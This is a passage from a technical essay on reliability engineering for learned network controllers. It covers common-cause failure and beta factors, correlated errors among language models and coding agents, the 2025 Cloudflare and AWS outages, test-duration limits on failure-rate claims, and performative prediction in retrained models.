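The other method tested, the dynamic flowgraph method, avoids much of this growth by using less detail. An engineer draws the variables as nodes and gives each a few values, such as −2 to +2 for the water level. Tables specify which inputs lead to which outputs, and after what delay. Software can then trace the graph forwards from a fault or backwards from a failure.

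Tracing backwards produces prime implicants, which resemble minimal cut sets but can also include times and conditions other than breakdowns, such as "the valve is stuck while less water enters than leaves as steam". This gives the physical condition that matters instead of the exact second of the failure, and it is much easier to read than a million histories.

The backward search looks for the shortest path to each failure, so it can miss longer ones. Suppose the valve sticks while too little water is entering. The level starts to fall, but steam production is also falling and may drop below the inflow before the water runs too low. The level then rises until it is too high. Cell-to-cell mapping found histories like this, which the prime implicants did not explicitly include. The 2006 report also cites experiments in which methods based on such graphs worked for proportional controllers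 but not necessarily for controllers that respond to accumulated past errors.

Detailed models can introduce errors of their own. About 880 seconds into one simulation, the water level started to swing again. The swings came from the simulated control program, which calculated an integral by refining an estimate until two successive values were nearly equal. At that moment the first two estimates were both almost zero, so the program stopped too early and used the wrong value. The same code in a real controller could have disturbed the water supply even though no part had failed.

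### Why failure data are the hardest problem

The researchers thought that better software and more computing power could overcome most of the difficulties with dynamic methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 report names the acceptability of the failure data as the hardest to address. Experts did not agree on how to quantify software reliability, or even on whether the concept makes sense. The 2006 review had already found that no method was known to have data that much of the profession would accept.

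Dynamic models need more detailed data than a simple fault tree. A record of how often a valve controller fails is not enough, because the model needs separate rates for freezing, losing the signal and sending arbitrary commands. To estimate such rates, the researchers proposed fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into the real controller and count how many it detects. If a device develops a certain kind of fault at rate λ and detects a fraction C of them, the rate of undetected faults is

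λ × (1 − C).

With λ = 0.00001 per hour and C = 0.99, the rate of undetected faults is one in 10 million hours. If C is actually 0.95, the rate is five times as high, so a small error in C has a large effect. The calculation also treats all injected faults as equally likely, which real faults may not be.

A fault tree that includes software failures also needs a probability for them, so this is not a reason to return to fault trees. Either kind of model can still be useful without probabilities. Engineers can use the 64 sequences and the prime implicants to see which combinations to guard against, even if nobody knows how often they occur.

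### The case for the traditional methods

While Ohio State worked on dynamic methods, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had Brookhaven National Laboratory examine the established ones. The resulting report, *Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods for Digital Systems* (2008), defines traditional methods as those that do not explicitly model the interactions between a plant system and the physical processes, or the timing of those interactions. By this definition, a Markov chain of part failures is traditional, while one that also includes the water level is dynamic.

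The Brookhaven researchers concluded that event trees, fault trees and Markov models appear useful for digital control systems but have limitations that need more research. They too chose a digital feedwater controller as an example, and examined how it could fail at three levels of detail, from the whole system down to the main components of a single module. Such an analysis can reveal a great deal about how broken hardware affects the controller, without simulating the water.

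The two groups disagree less than their methods suggest. The Ohio State researchers accept that fault trees may be adequate for digital systems with simpler interactions. They describe their own 2007 work as a proof of concept, and did not set out to show that dynamic methods would change the calculated failure frequencies much. The Brookhaven project generally did not estimate the risk from software faults, so its favourable conclusion is of little help in assessing a controller that keeps running but gives the wrong commands.

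## Does redundancy still help when network functions share data or a model?

The figure of 1.6 minutes of downtime a year for the chain of three duplicated functions depends on the copies failing independently (assumption 3). In practice, the copies often run the same program, read the same data and receive the same update at the same time. When one cause makes several redundant parts fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

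### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failure divides a copy's failures into two groups. A share β, the beta factor, strikes both copies together, and the rest strike each copy separately. If each copy is down for a fraction q of the time, the pair is down for about

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With β = 0 this is the old product, and with β = 1 the pair is no better than a single copy. For the chain, with q = 0.001, the results are:

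| β | Unavailability of one pair | Downtime of the chain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1.6 minutes |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 3.2 minutes |
| 0.05 | 0.000051 | 80 minutes |
| 1 | 0.001 | 26 hours |

If one failure in a thousand affects both copies, downtime is double what it would be if the copies failed independently. If 5% of failures affect both, common causes account for 98% of the downtime. A third copy would then hardly help unless it were immune to the causes that the first two share.

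The hard part of using the formula is finding β. Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues, in *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, describe how they chose it for digital protection systems in nuclear plants. They treat redundant channels that run the same software as completely dependent (β = 1). For software functions with different inputs and algorithms, they recommend a value between 0.001 and 0.1, chosen by expert judgement. In the example, that range would put the chain's downtime between 3 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes a year.

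They also warn against assuming too much dependence, because an imaginary total failure can hide more realistic ones. Their company's processor modules had run for 250 million hours without a common-cause software failure, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 in 250 million hours. They credit the design, in which the software runs the same instructions in the same order whatever the sensors read. This is less reassuring for a learned controller, because a simple neural network also performs the same calculations for every input and can still output the wrong action when the input is unfamiliar.

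### Two copies of one controller

A central controller is a single point of failure, and the usual remedy is a spare. Di Mauro and colleagues cite a survey of mobile core networks that recommends a hot standby, a second controller that is already running and can take over if the main controller's server breaks. The two run on separate hardware, so β for hardware faults can be small.

To take over smoothly, the standby needs the same program and data as the main controller. A frozen learned controller is a fixed rule, so two copies with the same readings choose the same action. If the main controller would switch off the cell beside the stadium on the night of the concert, the standby would too. For decision errors, β is therefore close to 1. It is slightly lower only if the copies take readings at different moments or choose actions partly at random.

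An engineer therefore needs a separate β for each kind of failure. Suppose each copy is down for 0.001 of the time and makes harmful decisions for another 0.001. With β = 0.05 for crashes and β = 1 for decisions, the pair fails for

0.000051 + 0.001 = 0.00105

of the time. A single copy would fail for 0.002 of the time, so the standby removes nearly half of the failures, and further copies can remove almost nothing more. A block diagram that includes only the crashes would give 0.000051, about a twentieth of the true figure.

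Copies of a hand-written program share its bugs in the same way. A learned controller also makes mistakes that aren't caused by bugs, like those of China Mobile's traffic classifier, and its copies share these too.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents using the same language model failed together on 6,000 tasks, with ordinary code checking the results. One agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. That is 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

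In that test, one agent passed its work to the other, so some of the overlap may come from errors the second agent inherited. But the overlap was still about 83% when agents with the same model each did the task without seeing the other's work.

### Programs that different people wrote

If copies share their mistakes, an operator can buy controllers with different designs, which engineers call diverse redundancy. A crashed controller is easy to identify because it stops responding, but when two working controllers disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Designers therefore often run three and take a majority vote. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.000003 for p = 0.001.

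Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

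The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the same case. The common faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both universities.

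The published counts from this experiment can also be read as evidence that diversity helps, though the experiment is often remembered as evidence against it. An average program failed on 702 of the million tests, and an average pair failed together on about 13. That is 36 times as often as independence predicts, but only about 2% of a single program's failures, so β in the chain was roughly 0.02. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work.

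Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 versions in three programming languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the number of tests, out of a million, on which two or more versions failed:

| Versions | Expected if independent | Observed |
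|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' observed totals are nearly the same in all three languages, which suggests that the agents misread the same part of the specification. Ron and colleagues still found that groups of versions were more reliable on average than single programs.

### Models that learned from the same data

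Learned controllers can share mistakes even if different companies built them. Suppose two vendors train different kinds of model on the same operator's records, and those records include no concert nights. Both models may predict little traffic near the stadium on the night of a concert. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues that combined different types of conventional machine-learning model, including a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On tasks involving hospital readmissions and network intrusion detection, the models were wrong together 3.53 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

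Most of the recent measurements concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. An operator who picks the two best products on the market may therefore get less diversity than having two suppliers suggests. The study doesn't establish how much of the agreement comes from shared training data.

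Such correlations quickly use up the benefit of extra models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes to which k models are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine models are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent models would have reached about 94%. Some of the questions are ambiguous even to people, but Kohli calculated that shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall.

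In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but majority voting did not reliably select it.

### How much different models help

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that connects these correlations to the beta factor. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

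p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both have the same small error rate p, this is close to ρp, so ρ plays the role of β.

One study tested pairs of models on false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the two from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another kind of classifier. The study concludes that the benefit of mixing families is largely illusory.

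That conclusion depends partly on how often the models were wrong. At an error rate of 20%, two independent models would be wrong together 4% of the time, and lowering the correlation would not reduce that 4%. At an error rate of 0.1%, nearly all joint errors come from the correlation, so reducing it from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove more than a quarter of them. The remaining joint errors would still be about 260 times as frequent as with independent models. If the decision errors in the chain behaved like this, the chain would fail for about 7 hours a year, compared with 26 hours for identical copies and 1.6 minutes for independent models.

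Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a moderate benefit from replacing one agent with a different model when the agents worked separately. The overlap in the agents' failures fell from about 83% to between 62% and 64%. Whether the new model came from the same vendor or another made no consistent difference.

A vote can still protect against a weak model. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three different models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from web pages, ten times each. The best model made no mistakes, and the other two failed 7 and 30 times. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures. It missed one because a server error had removed one model, and the fallback rule then required the other two to agree. The vote was slightly worse than the best model alone, but an operator may not know in advance which model is best.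 The researchers had to assume the value of the beta factor in their calculation because nine chemicals are too few to estimate it.

More data would not fully solve this problem if engineers tested the models only in pairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two cases in which three agents each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together equally often in both cases. All three succeed together 39% of the time in one case and 33% in the other, but a standard statistical model fitted to the pairs gives 39% for both. In the 33% case, the model's lower limit was at or below the true rate in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% of trials with 2,000. The extra data narrowed the range around the wrong number.

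Chen (2026) compared 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that on open-ended mathematics and programming tasks, all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. No voting rule can select a correct answer when every model is wrong. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of AI components unless there is evidence that the components fail independently.

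Bhardwaj and colleagues instead assume nothing about dependence and calculate the lowest reliability consistent with the joint test results. For four agents that all succeeded on 53% of tasks, this minimum was 25% based on results for single agents and pairs, and 41% when they added results for groups of three.

None of these experiments used controllers from a mobile network. The overlap ranged from about 2% for the students' programs to more than 60% for agents with different models, so an operator can't take a value of β from them and would have to measure it by running its own controllers side by side.

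### One wrong reading for everyone

Controllers with different designs and different training can still fail together if they read the same wrong number. In a mobile network, that number might be an outdated measurement in the Shared Data Layer or a bad NWDAF forecast. Enzinna and colleagues add a dependence between two protective functions when both use the same pressure sensor. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copying the last AI agent in a sequence can't correct an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage. A monitor that reads the same data as the controller can also be misled by errors in that data.

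Sharing a data store between functions that must all work can reduce total failure time. Suppose the chain has three functions with two copies each, and all six copies depend on one store that is wrong 0.01% of the time. This adds 53 minutes of failure a year. If each function had its own equally reliable store, shared only by its two copies, the three stores would add 158 minutes, because any of them could stop the chain. Sharing does damage when copies that are supposed to replace each other depend on the same store. An engineer who included the single store in the β of each pair would count it three times.

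### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Two large cloud outages in the autumn of 2025 began with data that redundant machines shared. No learned controller made the bad decision in either outage.

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out unwanted automated visitors, or bots. A machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to compute the score. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its entire network so that the model could keep up with new attacks (Cloudflare, 2025).

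At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query then returned duplicate rows, which more than doubled the number of features in the file. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. When the oversized file arrived, the newest version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which made the engineers suspect an attack. They installed an older file by hand, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

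Cloudflare's thousands of redundant servers didn't help, because they all received the same file. Cloudflare also had some accidental diversity, since it was still moving customers from an older version of the software to the new one. The file crashed the new version. It also made the old version give every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors.

Sending each new file to a few machines first would have limited the damage but also slowed the response to new bots. Cloudflare's planned fixes include checking its own files as strictly as data from outside users and adding more switches that turn off a feature everywhere at once.

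### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, a program called the Planner regularly produced a plan containing a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each ran independently in a separate group of data centres, but they all applied the same plans to the same DNS records.

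On the night of 19 October, events happened in this order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started to delete plans that were much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
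5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address from the record.

The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. Customers couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB through its main address for almost three hours.

Other services took longer to recover. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to renew contact with each one, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Like the retry storms described earlier, this overload continued after its trigger had gone. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but launches of new virtual servers did not fully return to normal until the following afternoon.

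All three Enactors followed rules that programmers had written, and AWS does not report a hardware breakdown as the cause. The beta-factor model can't represent this failure, even with β = 1. In that model, adding a second copy may not help, but it never makes the system less reliable. This failure needed two Enactors, because a single one would have had no other Enactor's plan to overwrite.

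## What failure rate does a learned controller have, and can testing establish it?

The calculations of joint failure assumed a figure for a single controller, such as making harmful decisions 0.001 of the time. For servers, engineers take such figures from failure records, which works if the rates are stable enough to estimate (assumption 4). Among learned controllers, the rate should be easiest to estimate for a frozen one, whose parameters don't change between releases.

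### From wrong decisions to a failure rate

A frozen controller doesn't wear out. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, pointed out that a program's faults are there from the start. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. The inputs that make a program fail form its failure region. For a learned controller, this region contains every input for which it chooses a harmful action. If the controller makes d decisions per hour, then

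failure rate = d × P(input in the failure region).

With one decision per second and P = 0.0000001, the failure rate is 3,600 × 0.0000001 = 0.00036 per hour, so the MTBF is about 2,800 hours.

P depends on both the controller and its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. If a new stadium opens and the network enters the failure region ten times as often, the MTBF falls to about 280 hours, even though none of the model's parameters has changed. Unlike a worn bearing, the model can't be fixed by swapping in a new copy, which would fail just as often. The change would still look like wear on a chart, and Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe AI models as ageing when their data drift.

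Hardware failure rates vary with operating conditions. A power supply, for example, fails more often when it runs hot, and engineers can allow for the temperature. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that software has no such stress factor, because particular combinations of events make it fail. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. An MTBF for a learned controller therefore means little without the operational profile under which it was measured.

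The formula also counts wrong decisions, not incidents. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a system's inputs form a path that can enter the failure region and stay there for a while. If each visit lasts a minute, the controller above makes 60 wrong decisions in a row and then none for 19 years on average, and the operator has to decide whether to count each run as 60 failures or one.

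### How a controller changes its own inputs

Engineers often test a new controller on data recorded while an older one was running. Even accurate recordings can give the wrong failure rate, because a controller's decisions affect the inputs it later receives. Suppose a learned energy-saving controller makes a harmful choice whenever a neighbouring cell is more than 90% full. Under the old hand-written rules, one reading in 10 million was above that level. The new controller switches off more cells, so their phones move to neighbouring cells and such readings become ten times as common. At one decision per second, engineers would estimate an MTBF of 2,800 hours from the recordings, but the MTBF in service would be 280 hours.

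Any new controller in a feedback loop can have this effect, including a hand-written one. The effect is harder to handle with a learned controller because nobody wrote down the failure region, so engineers don't know which readings to watch for. If they retrain the model on live data, the shifted inputs also affect the next version.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical treatment of this effect. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of the data that arise while that model is in use. The model's expected loss, or average error, is then

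PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution, but here θ appears twice. The same is true of the failure rate:

failure rate(θ) = d × P(input in F(θ)), with the input drawn from D(θ),

where F(θ) is the failure region. A new version changes both the region and how often the inputs fall in it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that when engineers repeatedly retrain a model on the data its predecessor produced, the models converge if the data react weakly enough to a change of model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data shift per unit of change in the parameters, γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If ε is larger, retraining may never converge.

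Suppose a model forecasts the evening load on a cell as a percentage of its capacity, and the network moves phones away in proportion to the forecast:

actual load = a − ε × forecast.

Each week engineers retrain the model so that its next forecast equals the load they have just measured. With a = 60 and ε = 0.5, the forecasts run 60, 30, 45, 37.5, 41.3 and approach 40. With a = 88 and ε = 1.2, a forecast of exactly 40 would also come true, but if the first forecast is 50, the next ones are 28, 54.4, 22.7 and 60.7. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1, so the theorem covers only the first case. Weekly retraining is a slow feedback loop around the fast one. Each retraining multiplies the deviation from 40 by −ε, just as the eigenvalues multiplied the two thermostats' deviations at each step.

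The proof requires a loss function with a single, clearly curved minimum, which a neural network's loss generally lacks as a function of the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the problem in terms of the model's predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to models that learn continuously. It proves convergence for any learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

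A stable model is easier to test because retraining no longer shifts its data. Data recorded while the model is running therefore represent the inputs it will receive later, provided that nothing else changes. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, but new phones and buildings also alter a network's traffic. A stable model can still perform badly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest expected loss.

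### How many hours does a test need?

Suppose the inputs do stay the same, so that the controller has a constant failure rate λ. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most λ, an engineer needs a test so long that a worse controller would pass it at most 5% of the time. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

| Operation without a failure | Rate supported at 95% confidence | Equivalent MTBF |
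|---|---|---|
| 168 hours (a week) | 0.018 per hour | 56 hours |
| 8,760 hours (a year) | 0.00034 per hour | 2,900 hours |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 0.00001 per hour | 100,000 hours |

One failure during the test raises the last requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

If the operator replaces the model every week and judges each version only by its own record, a single controller never gets past the first row. It might be excellent, but a week of perfect operation can't distinguish it from one that fails every few days. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

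t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a perfect week, the odds of another perfect week are therefore even.

Both 1993 papers addressed much stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies an MTBF of about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. A rate of 0.00001 per hour is only "moderate" reliability on their scale. The amount of evidence required for a network controller that stays frozen for years is therefore large but not unreasonable.

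Slow loops can also be tested faster than real time. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes only 1.2 million decisions in 300,000 hours, and a computer can run through those quickly. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can work for systems that receive inputs slowly, although checking whether each answer is right may take longer than producing it. However, testing a feedback loop requires a simulator that shows how phones and neighbouring cells respond to each action, rather than just a replay of old recordings. The test result is only as accurate as that simulator.

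Prior knowledge can also shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an engineer states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the calculation assumes the least favourable probability distribution that fits them. Such a belief might come from verifying a simple safety mechanism without relying on the learned part.

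Suppose this mechanism makes an engineer 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.000001 per hour. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the permitted 0.00001. The confidence that the controller meets the requirement after T hours without a failure is then

0.9·e^(−0.000001T) / (0.9·e^(−0.000001T) + 0.1·e^(−0.00001T)).

This confidence reaches 95% after about 83,000 hours, or 9.5 years instead of 34. It is the probability that the requirement is met, which differs from the kind of confidence behind the 34-year figure. After one week, it has risen only from 90% to 90.01%. If the operator replaces the model weekly, nearly all the confidence in it would therefore come from the safety mechanism.

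### Can 10,000 cells supply the hours?

A mobile operator could argue that running the same model in many cells shortens the test. Together, 10,000 cells accumulate 300,000 hours in 30 hours. A week without a failure gives 1.68 million cell-hours and supports a failure rate of 0.0000018 per cell-hour, well below the target.

This is a strong reply for failures with local causes, such as an unusual arrangement of buildings around one cell. But the calculation treats every cell-hour as an independent sample from the same operational profile, and cells share weather, public holidays, phone updates and forecasts. If the model fails on a traffic pattern that occurs across the country one night a year, such as New Year's Eve, a week of data has only about a 2% chance of including that night, even if it comes from ten thousand cells.

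Even a slight correlation between cells greatly weakens the evidence. Kohli's formula for the number of independent votes among similar models gives a rough estimate of the effect. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 cells provide about as much evidence as 99 independent ones. The week then supports a rate of about 0.00018 per cell-hour, a hundred times higher than the simple calculation gives.

A fleet also has more failures than a single cell. At 0.00001 failures per cell-hour, a network of 10,000 cells has a failure every ten hours on average. A week without a failure is still only 168 hours of evidence about the network, so it supports the same 0.018 failures per hour as before. The reply therefore helps an operator estimate how often a typical cell fails, but not how often the network has a failure.

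Test evidence is also weaker when failures cluster in time. Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. Suppose a controller gets one decision in 1,000 wrong. If its errors are independent, it has about one chance in 22,000 of making 10,000 decisions without an error. But if each error has a 99% chance of being followed immediately by another, errors come in long, rare bursts, and the chance of an error-free run rises to about 90%. A long run without errors may therefore mean that the controller is reliable or that a burst hasn't started yet. Salako and Zhao found that in some cases an assessor should have more confidence in a system after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

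The hours count as evidence only if engineers can recognise a failure. When a controller switches off a cell, nobody can measure how much traffic that cell would have carried. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a similar problem with a car's safety monitor. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The paper also shows that logs which record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. An energy controller's log should therefore distinguish between switching off a cell that people need and leaving an empty one on.

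### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

An operator probably can't count the old version's hours towards the new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. It also says that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers can't explain what has changed inside them.

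Mishra and colleagues are more optimistic. They apply failure rates and MTBF directly to AI systems and treat each release as a repair that leaves the system "better than new". Developers aim for that, but a release may fall short. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a fix for one known fault can introduce a worse one. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so the new model may improve on average and still fail on inputs the old one handled well.

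Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what a belief in improvement is worth. Suppose the old version fails on a known share p of its decisions, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. Before any test of the new version, its expected probability of failure could be as high as

1 − (1 − p)·c.

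With p = 0.0001 and c = 0.99, this is about 0.01, a hundred times the old figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, because nothing limits how bad the new version could be if the belief is wrong.

Even an assessor who is certain that the new version is better shouldn't simply transfer the old beliefs to it, because the improvement may have replaced an obvious defect with one that is harder to find. Suppose the assessor thought the old version had a 90% chance of failing once in a million decisions and a 10% chance of failing once in 10. The new version is certainly no worse, but its bad case might be one failure in 100. After 100 decisions without a failure, the assessor could practically rule out a rate of 1 in 10, but not 1 in 100. The expected probability of failure is then about 0.0004, some 300 times higher than if the assessor had used the old beliefs.

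*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a newer method for estimating how much old evidence still counts when operating conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer with the same software, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these favourable conditions, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work, so the method doesn't yet cover a retrained controller.

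Frequent releases create a further problem, even if every version gets a proper test. A test at 95% confidence can let a bad version through 5% of the time. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) calculates that, in the worst case, where every version is bad, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds one half after 14 updates. With weekly releases, it would reach 93% within a year. A competent developer should do better than this. The paper proposes dividing a fixed lifetime risk among the updates. Spreading a 5% risk evenly over 52 releases would raise the requirement for each one from 300,000 failure-free hours to about 695,000.

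### What 479 disengagements can show

Few operators publish failure records for learned controllers, but companies that test self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, the occasions on which a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues, whose wider aim is to adapt reliability engineering to AI, reanalysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019. Their model for each company was

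expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt),

where α sets the starting level and β is the monthly trend.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Trend β | Overdispersion | Corrected standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
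| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

The miles are the exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Waymo reported the most disengagements, so it looks worst if the miles are ignored, but it had the fewest per mile. Zoox had about seven times as many per mile as Waymo.

Overdispersion measures how much the monthly counts vary around the fitted trend. It should be close to 1 if disengagements occur independently at the fitted rate. It is fairly close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox, so the standard statistics for counting failures suit their data fairly well. The counts for Waymo and Pony AI have two to three times the variance the model predicts, which makes the estimated trends less certain than they appear. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the overdispersion.

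Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month. Before the correction, the standard error was 0.011, which put the trend 1.9 standard errors from zero and made it borderline evidence of improvement. The correction reduced this to 1.3 standard errors, too few to distinguish the trend from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI, about 7% and 14% a month, remained clear.

It is less clear what improved. Pan and colleagues caution that changes in the fleets or their routes could explain some of the extra variation, and their model ignores differences between vehicles. Zhao and colleagues note that companies usually update their cars during road testing, so a trend over two years combines many versions and gives no failure rate for any of them. They also argue against basing safety decisions on an extrapolated disengagement trend. A disengagement is not a crash, and the count excludes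 dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. A mobile operator that counted how often its engineers override a learned controller would have the same problem, because the count would also fall if the engineers stopped checking.

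## What happens to a Markov model when the controller learns in service?

A controller that doesn't learn in service follows one rule between releases, so engineers can at least try to estimate its failure rate. One that does learn changes its rule with every new batch of readings. This conflicts with the fifth assumption, that the system's future depends only on its present state and that the engineer has listed that state. Markov chains could represent retry storms and stuck valves once engineers added queue length or water level to the state. The obvious next step is to add what the controller has learned.

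### What the state "up" leaves out

Suppose an energy-saving controller keeps a running estimate m of the evening demand around its radio cell, as a percentage of the cell's capacity. Every evening it measures the demand x and updates the estimate:

m(t+1) = 0.9·m(t) + 0.1·x(t).

The controller switches the cell off for the next evening if m is below 20. Suppose two copies of this controller each run a cell beside a different stadium. A season of concerts has brought m to 30 at one stadium, while the other has been quiet and m is 12. Tonight both stadiums hold a concert. The cell with m = 30 stays on, and the cell with m = 12 switches off and drops calls.

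Both controllers were up an hour before the concert, so a two-state chain gives them the same failure rate. Their histories show that the rates differ:

P(failure in the next hour | up now, past demand) ≠ P(failure in the next hour | up now).

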